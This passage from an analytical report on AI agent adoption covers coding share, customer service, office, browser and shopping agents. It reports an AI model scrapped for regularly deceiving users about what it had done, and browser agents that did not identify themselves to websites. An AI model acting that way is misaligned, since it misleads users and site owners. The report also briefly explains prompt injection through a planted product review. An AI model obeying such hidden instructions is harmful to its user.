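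Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

Anthropic interprets this as evidence that understanding the problem matters more than being able to program. That is plausible, and the pattern persisted when Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value. But some of the link between expertise and success could come from how they were measured, because Claude rated both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests also produces the evidence that verified success requires. Another was whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse, which may depend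 partly on how well the session was going.

The transcripts also end before anyone knows whether the code was useful, so a script that passes its tests but is never used counts as a success. Since all the sessions were interactive, the 70% figure applies to people who were present to make the decisions.

### Google DeepMind's figures

In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory published the figures itself.

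Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives more precise numbers for September. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merged pull requests were fully autonomous. A pull request counted as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so an agent could receive an assignment and one correction and still qualify. The other 88.1% covers everything from three brief instructions to an engineer rewriting the central part of a program.

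DeepMind also examined whether AI had sped up its research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. According to Decrypt, the laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

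AI can write nearly all the code without speeding up research much if coding wasn't the main cause of delay. Training a large model takes months, and researchers also have to wait for chips and for the experimental results they need to decide what to try next.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic in November, when he said on DeepMind's podcast that agents controlled part of the laboratory's computing budget and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. He also said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, was still far off (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). DeepMind didn't disclose how much of the budget the agents controlled.

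In an interview published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The term here referred to AI that helps researchers design, train and debug new models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) noted that he didn't claim the process ran without people, and reported that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

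The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. AI's contribution may have grown since the measurements for the October report, but models released by mid-November must have been in development well before then. Releasing four variants in five weeks is also not the same as doing research faster. The October report is better evidence because it is based on a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu put no number on the effect.

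DeepMind's result may not hold for its competitors. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

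### How the forecasts turned out

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong by its deadline. He didn't limit it to one company, and as a claim about all code it missed by a wide margin. Most public projects showed no sign of a coding agent in October 2025. This evidence is indirect, because people also use AI that leaves no trace, but it is very hard to reconcile with a 90% share.

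The forecast was closer to correct at Anthropic, but still wrong. About seven months after Amodei made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines merged across the company. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% when counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away. Redwood based these estimates partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

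Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research blamed Amodei more than the journalists who repeated the stronger version, and argued that Anthropic should publish a precise figure and explain its method of measurement.

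The later figures suggest that Amodei was wrong more about the timing than the trend. Anthropic reported more than 80% in May 2026, and DeepMind reached 91% in September, a year after the end of his forecast range. The companies may count differently, since Anthropic's figure is for merged code and DeepMind's is for code changes.

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI "may" write essentially all code by March 2026, so no result could strictly refute him. The forecast was premature for Anthropic. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's, Fortune reported. Anthropic's published figure four months later was more than 80%. If the share had been close to 100%, the company would probably have said so. Amodei's description of what programmers would still do has held up better than the rest of his answer.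 A year later, people made most of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions.

By the end of 2025, the best agents could write competent code to a clear specification, but they mostly could not work out what an unclear request required or find obscure faults. Zuckerberg's forecast for that year therefore came true only if a mid-level engineer's job excludes those harder parts. On Anthropic's hardest internal engineering tasks, which have no clear specification and consist mainly of debugging, Claude succeeded about 26% of the time in late 2025, according to State of AI. By May 2026 it succeeded 76% of the time. Those tasks are harder than much of a mid-level engineer's work, but the jump suggests that even if the job includes the harder parts, the forecast was early by months rather than years.

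In April he forecast that AI would write most of Meta's code, meaning just over half, by October 2026. That has probably come true if Meta resembles Anthropic and DeepMind, but only Meta's own count of its code could confirm it. He also claimed that the AI would write better code than a very good engineer, which a high share would not confirm because it doesn't measure quality.

Amodei's most recent forecast is the most demanding, and its deadline is January 2027. For it to come true, AI would have to do most of the engineering, including choosing goals and designs, which people still mostly do. At DeepMind in September, nearly nine in ten merged changes took at least three rounds of human instruction, so AI there would have to become much more independent within four months.

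## Customer service and other office work

Office work rarely has an equivalent of a programmer's tests, so a wrong reply to a customer or a badly judged insurance claim can look just like a good one until somebody complains. *Measuring Agents in Production* gives the most detailed account of how companies build agents for such work. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners, mostly engineers, from July to October 2025, and interviewed 20 teams between April and November. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in full production and six were in the last stage of a pilot. In the 86 survey responses about deployed or piloted systems, finance and banking was the most common field (39% of those that named one), ahead of technology and corporate services.

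### Short runs and human checks

The study's best-known results come from different questions, and many respondents skipped some of them.

| Result | Systems | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 68% run at most ten steps before they need input | 60 | Steps within one part of a task |
| 74% rely on human evaluation | 31 | Any kind of human check, alone or with other methods |
| 92.5% serve people | 67 | 52% serve employees, 40% outside customers |

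Nearly half of the systems (47%) stopped within four steps, and only 7% had no limit. Prototypes and research systems ran longer. In interviews, teams said they kept runs short to make agents more reliable and to control cost and delay.

The survey asked when an agent needs input from its user, who is not always an employee, so the 68% is not the share of agents that employees supervise closely. The user of an AI agent for insurance work is an employee, while the user of a customer service agent is often the customer. A customer service agent might stop after three steps to ask the customer for an order number, then issue a refund that no employee sees. It would count as needing frequent input even though no employee supervises it.

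The 74% also doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", because respondents could choose several methods. Twenty-three of the 31 used human evaluation, 16 used a language model to judge the agent's output, and 12 used both. Human evaluation includes experts testing an agent before release, so an agent can count towards the 74% even if nobody reads its answers in daily use.

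Several of the interviewed teams combined the two methods in the same way. A second model scores each answer, the system accepts those above a set score, and experts handle the rest. Experts also check a sample of the accepted answers, for example 5%. If the system accepts 80 of 100 answers, experts read the other 20 and four of the 80, leaving 76 that nobody reads.

Most of the interviewed teams also limited what the agent could decide. Sixteen of the 20 used a structured sequence of steps, so under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, many of these systems are partly workflows. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it. Only one let an agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automatic checks on the result.

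### An insurance approval

One of the interviewed teams built an agent for insurance work. Pan and colleagues simplified their description of the agent's steps to protect the team's anonymity. The knee scan in this example is invented, but the steps follow the order in the study.

1. **Coverage lookup.** A doctor asks the insurer to approve a scan of a patient's knee. The agent finds the patient's policy and checks whether it covers the scan.
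2. **Medical necessity review.** The agent compares the doctor's notes with the insurer's conditions, for example that the patient has already tried physiotherapy.
3. **Risk identification.** The agent looks for problems, such as notes that contradict each other, and decides whether the case needs a person's attention.

The agent chooses how to complete each step, but it can't skip one or change what the step must produce. According to the study, insurance authorisation agents support nurses, and expert users like these make the final check on an agent's output. Waiting several minutes for that output is acceptable because a colleague would take much longer.

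The insurer has no quick way to tell whether the agent was right. It may discover a mistake only after a wrong approval has lost it money or a wrong refusal has delayed a patient's treatment. Building a set of test cases is also slow. One team in the study spent months writing about 40 scenarios, then six more months bringing the total to roughly 100. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no test set and relied on methods such as user feedback and live trials.

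### Who took part

Pan and colleagues set out to study successful agents, so their results can't show how common agents are or how often they fail. They recruited survey respondents through social media and at conferences and meetups about agents, and found interviewees through their own professional networks and similar events. Respondents who had worked on several systems could choose to answer about the most developed one.

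The 74% also comes from only 31 systems, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are now well over a year old, and builders may let current models run for longer. The study is still better evidence than most surveys of managers, because the people who answered knew how their systems worked.

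### Gartner's forecast for 2029

The largest promises about office work concerned customer service. Gartner (2025) forecast in March that by 2029 agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention, cutting operating costs by 30%. People who repeat the forecast often leave out "common". Gartner's announcement doesn't define "common" or "resolve", and the definition of either could change the result considerably.

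The 30% is much smaller than the 80%, which makes sense if the common issues are also the quick ones. Suppose a retailer's staff spend two minutes on each delivery question and 40 minutes on each disputed charge. If an agent answers 80 delivery questions and staff handle 20 disputes, the agent has resolved 80% of the cases but saved only 160 of 960 minutes, or 17% of the work. In August, Gartner (2025) similarly noted that customers already resolve many simple cases themselves, which leaves staff with harder ones. It expected that by the end of that year, 73% of customer service organisations would have software that assists their staff.

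In September, Gartner (2025) also forecast that by 2028 none of the 500 largest American companies would have fully eliminated human customer service. This is compatible with the first forecast, since a company whose agents resolve 80% of common issues still needs people for the rest. The September forecast is also very likely to be correct, because a company that kept even one person answering calls would satisfy it.

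Customers may use agents too, which would complicate any comparison over time. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) predicts that "machine customers" will start half of all service requests by 2030 and that the total volume will probably rise. If customers' agents ask about every parcel twice a day, a company's agent could resolve a much higher share of requests without saving staff any work.

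### What counts as a resolved case

A company can't easily tell whether it has solved a customer's problem. It can see whether the customer said thank you, asked for a person or stopped replying. Many companies therefore count a case as resolved if the conversation ends without a transfer to staff. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin and charges for each resolution, counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms the answer or leaves without asking for more help.

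Suppose 1,000 people contact a retailer's agent, each about one problem:

- The agent transfers 300 of them to staff.
- Another 450 confirm that the agent has solved the problem. For 50 of these, the promised refund never arrives.
- The other 250 stop replying. Of these, 130 have what they needed and 120 have given up.

The agent has solved 530 problems, but the retailer could report several different rates.

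| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed the answer | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| Agent solved the problem | 530 of 1,000 | 53% |
| No transfer to staff | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| No transfer, counting a return visit as a new case | 750 of 1,050 | 71% |
| No transfer, leaving out 200 "uncommon" problems | 700 of 800 | 88% |

In the fourth row, the 50 customers without refunds come back and the agent closes their cases a second time, so its failure slightly raises its score. The last row assumes that the retailer excludes 200 of the 300 transfers because they concerned unusual problems. A vendor could use that row to claim that Gartner's forecast of 80% had been met, while a customer group could cite the 53%.

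Making staff hard to reach would raise the "no transfer" rates further, because more customers would give up. Companies could measure success more fairly by waiting a week or two, counting return visits about the same problem as failures, and asking a sample of the customers who did not return what happened. They could also report the share of all problems resolved, not just common ones. Until companies publish such figures, Gartner's forecast will be very hard to judge, even after its deadline.

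### Klarna

The best-known customer service case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that they resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

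The fall in repeat inquiries is more informative than the share of chats, because customers tend to come back when an assistant closes their case wrongly. However, Klarna published all these figures itself, and a month is a short trial. The comparison with 700 staff suggests that many conversations were simple. Each person would have handled almost 3,300 in a month, or about three minutes per conversation when working 160 hours and handling one chat at a time.

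In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, starting with a very small trial of remote workers who could choose their hours.

Klarna kept the assistant, although many commentators took this news as proof that the replacement had failed. In November 2025 the company put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 full-time staff, up from 700. Klarna had apparently misjudged how many customers would want a person, or how much it mattered to them, while the assistant handled a growing amount of routine work. This is much stronger support for the forecast that agents will take over many simple cases than for the forecast that they will take over the whole department.

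Companies other than Klarna also hired people back. Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) wrote in *One year of agentic AI*, a McKinsey article based on the firm's work with clients, that some companies were rehiring people where agents had failed, but they didn't estimate how many.

### Salesforce's billion agents

In September 2024 Salesforce introduced Agentforce, its platform for building agents, with the aim of "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. A week later its chief executive, Marc Benioff, gave a shorter deadline, saying he wanted a billion agents with customers within 12 months (Fortune, 2024). The company intended the agents to do jobs such as customer service and scheduling sales meetings without human supervision.

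Salesforce had closed 5,000 Agentforce deals by the end of January 2025, more than 3,000 of them paid, according to CRN's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings*. The unpaid deals, up to 2,000, may have been trials. Salesforce later wrote that it had worked with more than 12,000 Agentforce customers over a year. The target of a billion agents would have required about 83,000 for each of 12,000 customers, more than most companies have employees, so it was almost certainly missed by a very wide margin.

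As with IDC's forecast, a count of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do. Revenue is better evidence that customers find Agentforce useful. In February 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $800 million, the amount current subscriptions would bring in over a year. That is substantial for a product less than 18 months old, but only about 2% of Salesforce's annual revenue, based on the $10 billion it took in during a single quarter a year earlier. The revenue figure doesn't show how many cases the agents resolved.

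By May 2026 Salesforce was reporting that "work units", its count of agents' activity, had grown by 350% in a quarter in Slack, its workplace chat program. Miami Herald (2026) also reported a new forecast by Benioff that more agents than people would be using Slack within two years. Salesforce could check this against its own records, but the result would depend on whether an agent that posts one automatic message counts as a user.

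Salesforce has also used agents in its own customer service. In September 2025 Benioff said they had allowed it to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. This is a larger change than Klarna's, but the figures again come only from a chief executive, and his company sells the agents.

### Early adopters change course

Salesforce's own use of agents went less well than its advertising suggested. The company built hundreds of agents for its own operations, then cut back to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, the senior vice president who oversees internal use of Salesforce's products. Lazzaro (September 2026) reported this and similar accounts from other companies in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*.

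For the first year, Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other businesses, counted its agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, then decided that the count "wasn't telling me the true story" and began to look at whole business processes. Neither Basile nor White knew how many of their company's workflows involved agents. If the people in charge at two of the most enthusiastic adopters don't know, managers who are asked in surveys how extensively their company uses agents must often be guessing.

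The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the beginning. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and depended on data that agents could handle well. It is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The most successful has been sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of each load of material depends on the by-products in it. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other product lines. The $500 million is the value of the invoices, which indicates how much Freeport-McMoRan trusts the system but is little guide to how much money it saved.

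Adobe, which makes design software, used agents to rebuild the internal help desk that serves more than 30,000 employees. The company judged the result partly by how quickly the desk closed requests, but Toni Vanwinkle, who helps lead its AI work, also wants to know what employees achieved with the time they saved. That is sensible, because resolution rates can be misleading when an agent closes a request quickly without solving the problem.

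Fortune chose these companies because they ranked highly for their use of agents in its survey. Businesses that tried agents and gave up would not be on the list, so the article covers only failures that companies recovered from. Lazzaro cites a Deloitte survey from August 2026 in which 74% of leaders expected nearly half of their business processes to be redesigned around agents within four years, but only 16% said they were prepared.

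### Cisco's 90,000 assistants

Estrada (2026), in *Cisco is rolling out AI agents...*, reported that from the end of July everyone at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, would have access to a personal agent that could answer questions and carry out tasks. Cisco paired the rollout with training and expected teams to compete to find new uses.

Cost was a major consideration in the design. Estrada notes that an ordinary chat may use a few thousand tokens, while a complex agent task can use hundreds of thousands or millions. If each of 90,000 employees ran one million-token task a day, the company would use 90 billion tokens daily. Cisco's system therefore selects a model for each request and avoids the most powerful models when a cheaper one is good enough. Much of the system runs on Cisco's own premises, which gives the company more control over cost and data.

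Cisco's rollout of AI assistants to its 90,000 employees seems to have gone ahead. At the end of October, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Cisco's DJ Sampath about the assistants' security in *How Cisco Secures Personal AI Assistants for 90,000 Employees*. But 90,000 is the number of people who have access to an assistant, not the number who use one. Business Today's *Cisco to roll out AI agents to all 90,000 employees from August* (2026) reports that Cisco executives called adoption at this scale painful.

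In July, Cisco's chief financial officer, Mark Patterson, described uses of AI that mostly produce material for a person to read. His own agent compares Cisco's results with those of its competitors, and another tool predicts what analysts will ask about the company's finances. Patterson estimated that AI writes at least 80% to 90% of the first draft of the section of Cisco's public filings in which management explains its results. Like the coding forecasts, this estimate doesn't show how much of the AI's output people keep or how long they spend checking it.

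### Which tasks run unattended

Some office agents already act without approval. Salesforce's website and events produce about 250,000 sales leads a week, and its staff used to follow up only the most promising quarter. An agent now writes to potential customers and works out which are worth pursuing. Nobody could realistically approve each message, since staff used to ignore nearly 190,000 leads a week. Salesforce says the agent generated $60 million of annualised "pipeline", which means possible sales, not completed ones.

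The table compares this with other cases in which the agent goes further or stops earlier.

| Task | What the agent does | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Following up weak sales leads (Salesforce) | Contacts the customer | Annoyance, or a sale that staff would not have pursued |
| Fixing faults in computer systems (Salesforce) | Applies many repairs itself | An outage, which monitoring can reveal within minutes |
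| Fixing faults in computer systems (a team in Pan and colleagues) | Proposes repairs for an engineer to carry out | The same |
| Approving medical treatment (Pan and colleagues) | Prepares the case for a nurse | Late treatment or a financial loss, discovered much later |
| Explaining results in a public filing (Cisco) | Writes most of a first draft | Misled investors and legal trouble |

The second and third rows describe much the same job with different amounts of autonomy. Salesforce reports that its agents detect 91% of incidents within eight minutes and fix 87% of those automatically in under 20 minutes. The team that Pan and colleagues interviewed doesn't let its agent change live systems. So the kind of task doesn't determine how much an agent does alone. Companies also differ in how well they can limit an agent's access and detect its errors, and in how much risk they will accept.

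Agents tend to work unattended where mistakes do little harm, are noticed quickly and can be corrected. They tend only to prepare drafts where harm would take longer to appear or a particular person is accountable for the result. Cisco's executives, for example, are responsible for what the company tells investors in its filings, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. Gartner's advice to automate "routine, low-risk tasks" is sound, but some routine tasks, such as refunds, carry more risk because money sent to the wrong customer is hard to recover. A retailer might therefore let an agent pay refunds of up to $50 by itself and have it prepare larger ones for an employee to approve.

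## Agents for individuals: browsers, shopping and OpenClaw

Kevin Weil forecast that ChatGPT would start doing things for people in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. For such errands, AI companies first offered individuals browser agents, which operate websites much as a person would. In 2026 they moved towards assistants that run all the time and take instructions by message. Few people use either so far. In mid-2026, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users used OpenAI's agents, and most of those who did used its coding agent.

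### How a browser agent uses a website

A browser agent runs the same loop as the agent that moved the dental appointment, with a browser as its main tool. At each step, the harness gives the model the current page, either as a screenshot or as text with a list of its buttons and boxes. The model replies with one action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing a date or scrolling down. The harness carries out the action and returns the resulting page. Every click needs a new response from the model, so a booking that takes a person two minutes may take the agent longer.

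Agents most often hand control back to the user at logins and payments. OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, worked in a browser on OpenAI's own computers, where the user was not logged in to anything. When it reached a password box, it paused and asked the user to take over. It took no screenshots while the user typed the password, and it resumed once the user returned control. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that works in the user's own browser. The user may already be logged in to email and shops there, so the agent has less reason to stop.

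Staufer and colleagues found that Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, required approval for sensitive operations, while Comet acted without asking once the user had started it. They gave Comet the highest autonomy rating in their index and found no published safety evaluation of its agent. Approval matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will follow them as if they came from its user. For example, a product review might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. If the agent has to ask before sending anything, the user at least has a chance to notice.

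Websites can't always tell when an agent is visiting. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use AI to answer paid surveys, tested browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity in February 2026. The agents left distinctive patterns of typing and clicking, and some refused to fill in the surveys on ethical grounds. They were inconsistent about identifying themselves, though Claude's agent identified itself correctly 33 times and incorrectly twice.

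### OpenAI's agents, from Operator to dots

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 for American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and replaced it in July with ChatGPT agent. The new product was meant for jobs such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported that the number of paying users who tried it each week fell from four million around its launch to below one million a few months later. OpenAI halved its forecast of revenue from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion.

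OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. Four million users was 11% of paying users but only 0.6% of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users. Even if all 35 million subscribers had used the agent, it would have reached only about 5% of weekly users. Either the goal assumed that OpenAI would soon offer the agent for free, or it referred to paying users and OpenAI met it briefly.

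The Information's source said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent was slow and unreliable, had security problems, and was unknown to some subscribers. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of first-time users of Operator and a rival called Manus, found similar confusion about what the agents could do, how detailed instructions should be, and what users should do while the agent worked. Participants judged the agents generously even when a task failed, which the researchers thought might partly reflect novelty. If so, good first impressions are a poor predictor of continued use, which is consistent with the fall from four million users.

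OpenAI turned for a time to specialised agents, such as one that researches products for shoppers. In July 2026 it tried a general agent again with ChatGPT Work, which carries out long tasks across a person's apps and files. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding agent, together had 10 million weekly users. That figure is the company's own estimate and doesn't show how many of those users pay or keep coming back, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026).

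In September OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports nearly 100 million paying users by the end of that month. The table compares the number of agent users with these totals, using 680 million weekly users for 2025 and 1.2 billion for 2026.

| Who | When | Number | Share of ChatGPT's weekly users |
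|---|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT agent, at its peak | July 2025 | 4 million | 0.6% |
| Users of ChatGPT agent | A few months later | Under 1 million | Under 0.15% |
| Users of Codex and ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | 10 million | 0.8% |
| All paying users | September 2026 | Nearly 100 million | 8% |

Most of the 10 million were probably programmers. Codex alone had roughly 8 million users in mid-July, which leaves about 2 million for ChatGPT Work, or somewhat more if many people used both. Over a million people used Codex for work other than software. Together, about 3 million people used OpenAI's agents for something besides programming, or a quarter of one percent of ChatGPT's users. The figure dates from ChatGPT Work's second week, so it is probably higher now.

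OpenAI released its newest agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working when the user is away, but asks before taking sensitive actions. The journalist Casey Newton tried one on his own work. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped fill in an insurance form after finding his lease and looking things up on city websites. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes the test. It also reports that, the day before the launch, OpenAI announced it was scrapping a newer model, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done.

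At first, only some paying customers could use dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended them worldwide to Plus, its cheaper subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, among other uses, that dots can notice when a television the user recently bought drops in price by $300, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The errands Weil forecast are therefore on offer in a mass-market subscription nearly two years later, but OpenAI has not yet reported how many people use dots for them.

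Google showed a browser agent, Project Mariner, as a research prototype in December 2024 and has since built similar abilities into Gemini. By July 2026 it also had Gemini Spark, an always-on assistant that takes instructions through Gmail. Google does not appear to have published user numbers for any of these. Meta heavily promoted its consumer agent, Muse, in September. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of the purchases people make through it.

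### What people asked Comet to do

The largest public study of a browser agent in use is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), which covers Comet from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. It draws on the records of millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries, and classifies every request made to the agent by a random sample of 100,000 of its users. A request counted as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected app such as email. Web searches did not count, so the definition is much stricter than the one Anthropic used in its study of tool calls.

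| Topic | Share of agentic requests | Most common task, with its share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36% | Creating or editing documents and forms (7%) |
| Learning and research | 21% | Help with course exercises (9%) |
| Media and entertainment | 16% | Searching social media posts and messages (3%) |
| Shopping | 10% | Searching for products (6%) |
| Jobs and careers | 7% | Completing job applications (2%) |
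| Travel and leisure | 7% | Searching for flights and other transport (3%) |

About 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. The most common task was help with course exercises, which appeared in over a quarter of students' requests. Perplexity had given university students early access and promoted Comet on campuses just as the autumn term began, so the study may overstate how much people in general would use such an agent for coursework.

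People working in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users, and use per head was much higher in richer countries. People in the first group to get access made nine times as many agentic requests, on average, as those who got access when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October. But the first group had 15 weeks of access and the last group had three at most, so the first group would have made about five times as many requests even if everyone had used the agent equally often. Longer access, rather than greater enthusiasm, therefore accounts for much of the gap.

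The study has other limits. Five of its six authors worked for Perplexity, and the absolute numbers in its growth charts are masked, so readers can't work out what share of Comet's users ever tried the agent. The sample excludes business accounts, private browsing and users who had opted out of having Perplexity train models on their data. Software did the classifying and, at the level of individual tasks, agreed with about 81% of 1,000 checked examples. Comet also predicts whether a request needs the agent, and about one in ten requests that start the agent don't need it.

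Most importantly, the records show what users asked agents to do but not whether the agents succeeded. A request to complete a job application counts the same whether the agent submitted it, got stuck on the second page or filled in the wrong employer. Yang and colleagues also warn against inferring how much of a task users delegated, since a user may hand over one small part and do the rest by hand.

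Few other studies measure how many people use such agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* inspected its main survey data from July and August 2025 and concluded that probably none of the respondents had used a browser agent. The respondents were paid to fill in web forms, so they had an obvious reason to automate the work, but usage limits and subscription costs made agents less practical than copying the questions into a chatbot.

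Comet is now free and also available on phones, and Perplexity has since given it a more capable agent. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people use it today.

### Who completes the purchase

Forecasts about AI shopping often count several kinds of sale together. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to recommend a quiet kettle. She might follow a link to a shop's website and buy one there, in which case the AI has only referred her. An agent might fill in the order and ask her to approve it. Or she might tell an agent to buy the kettle when its price falls below $40, and the agent could then pay overnight without asking her.

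Any shop that ChatGPT links to can receive referred visits without a new payment system. Claw Times cites an October 2025 study by the trade publication Modern Retail, which found that online shops earned little from these visits.

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users confirm an order, its delivery and the payment without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that it began with sellers on Etsy, and that OpenAI said more than a million merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, would follow "soon". In March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. An analyst quoted by Claw Times counted about 30 on Instant Checkout.

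Under 1% of shoppers completed a purchase, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%, according to *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) in Shopifreaks, a newsletter for online sellers. The comparison may be unfair, since people who ask a chatbot about a product may be less ready to buy than people already browsing a shop that sells it. Practical obstacles included the lack of systems to collect state sales taxes, which were not yet in place, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans*.

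OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout that month. ForkLog's *OpenAI Abandons Instant Checkout Feature in ChatGPT* reports that buyers would complete their purchases on sellers' websites, so for most of these sales ChatGPT would go back to referring buyers to the seller. Retailers could also build apps inside ChatGPT, but at the time only the grocery delivery company Instacart let people pay in one.

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It gives the agent a payment token in place of the card number, so the agent never has the card details. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) states that every purchase requires a security check, which *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a Face ID scan. An agent that finds a bargain overnight therefore has to wait for its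 owner to complete the check before buying.

| Way of paying | Who completes the purchase | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Link from ChatGPT to a shop's website | The person | Kept, and the main route after March 2026 |
| Instant Checkout | The person, inside the chat | Withdrawn in March 2026 after about six months |
| Instacart's app in ChatGPT | The person, inside the app | Kept in March 2026, when it was the only one of its kind |
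| ChatGPT Wallet | The agent, after the person passes a security check | Launched in November 2026 for American Pro subscribers |
| Comet | The agent, which may not ask first | Available since July 2025 |

Nobody has published a count of purchases that agents made alone, but records from Comet suggest an upper limit for 2025. Of requests about goods, 72% involved searching for products and 20% involved adding something to a basket. Fewer than 5% involved making a purchase, since purchasing is missing from the list of tasks that reached that share. Requests about services such as subscriptions and event tickets involved a purchase 20% of the time, but there were far fewer of them. Including bookings for travel, hotels and restaurants, only about 1% of all agentic requests asked the agent to buy or book anything. The share that ended with the agent paying unassisted must be lower still, because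 some attempts will have failed and some users will have typed in the payment details themselves.

Shops can also limit the use of these agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its wallet will work only if websites don't accidentally block agents and fraud checks recognise their payments as legitimate. Some blocking is deliberate. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent while shopping there. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user is no different from a human assistant. The web's existing rules don't settle the dispute, because website owners wrote them for search engines' crawlers, which copy pages but don't buy anything.

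### OpenClaw

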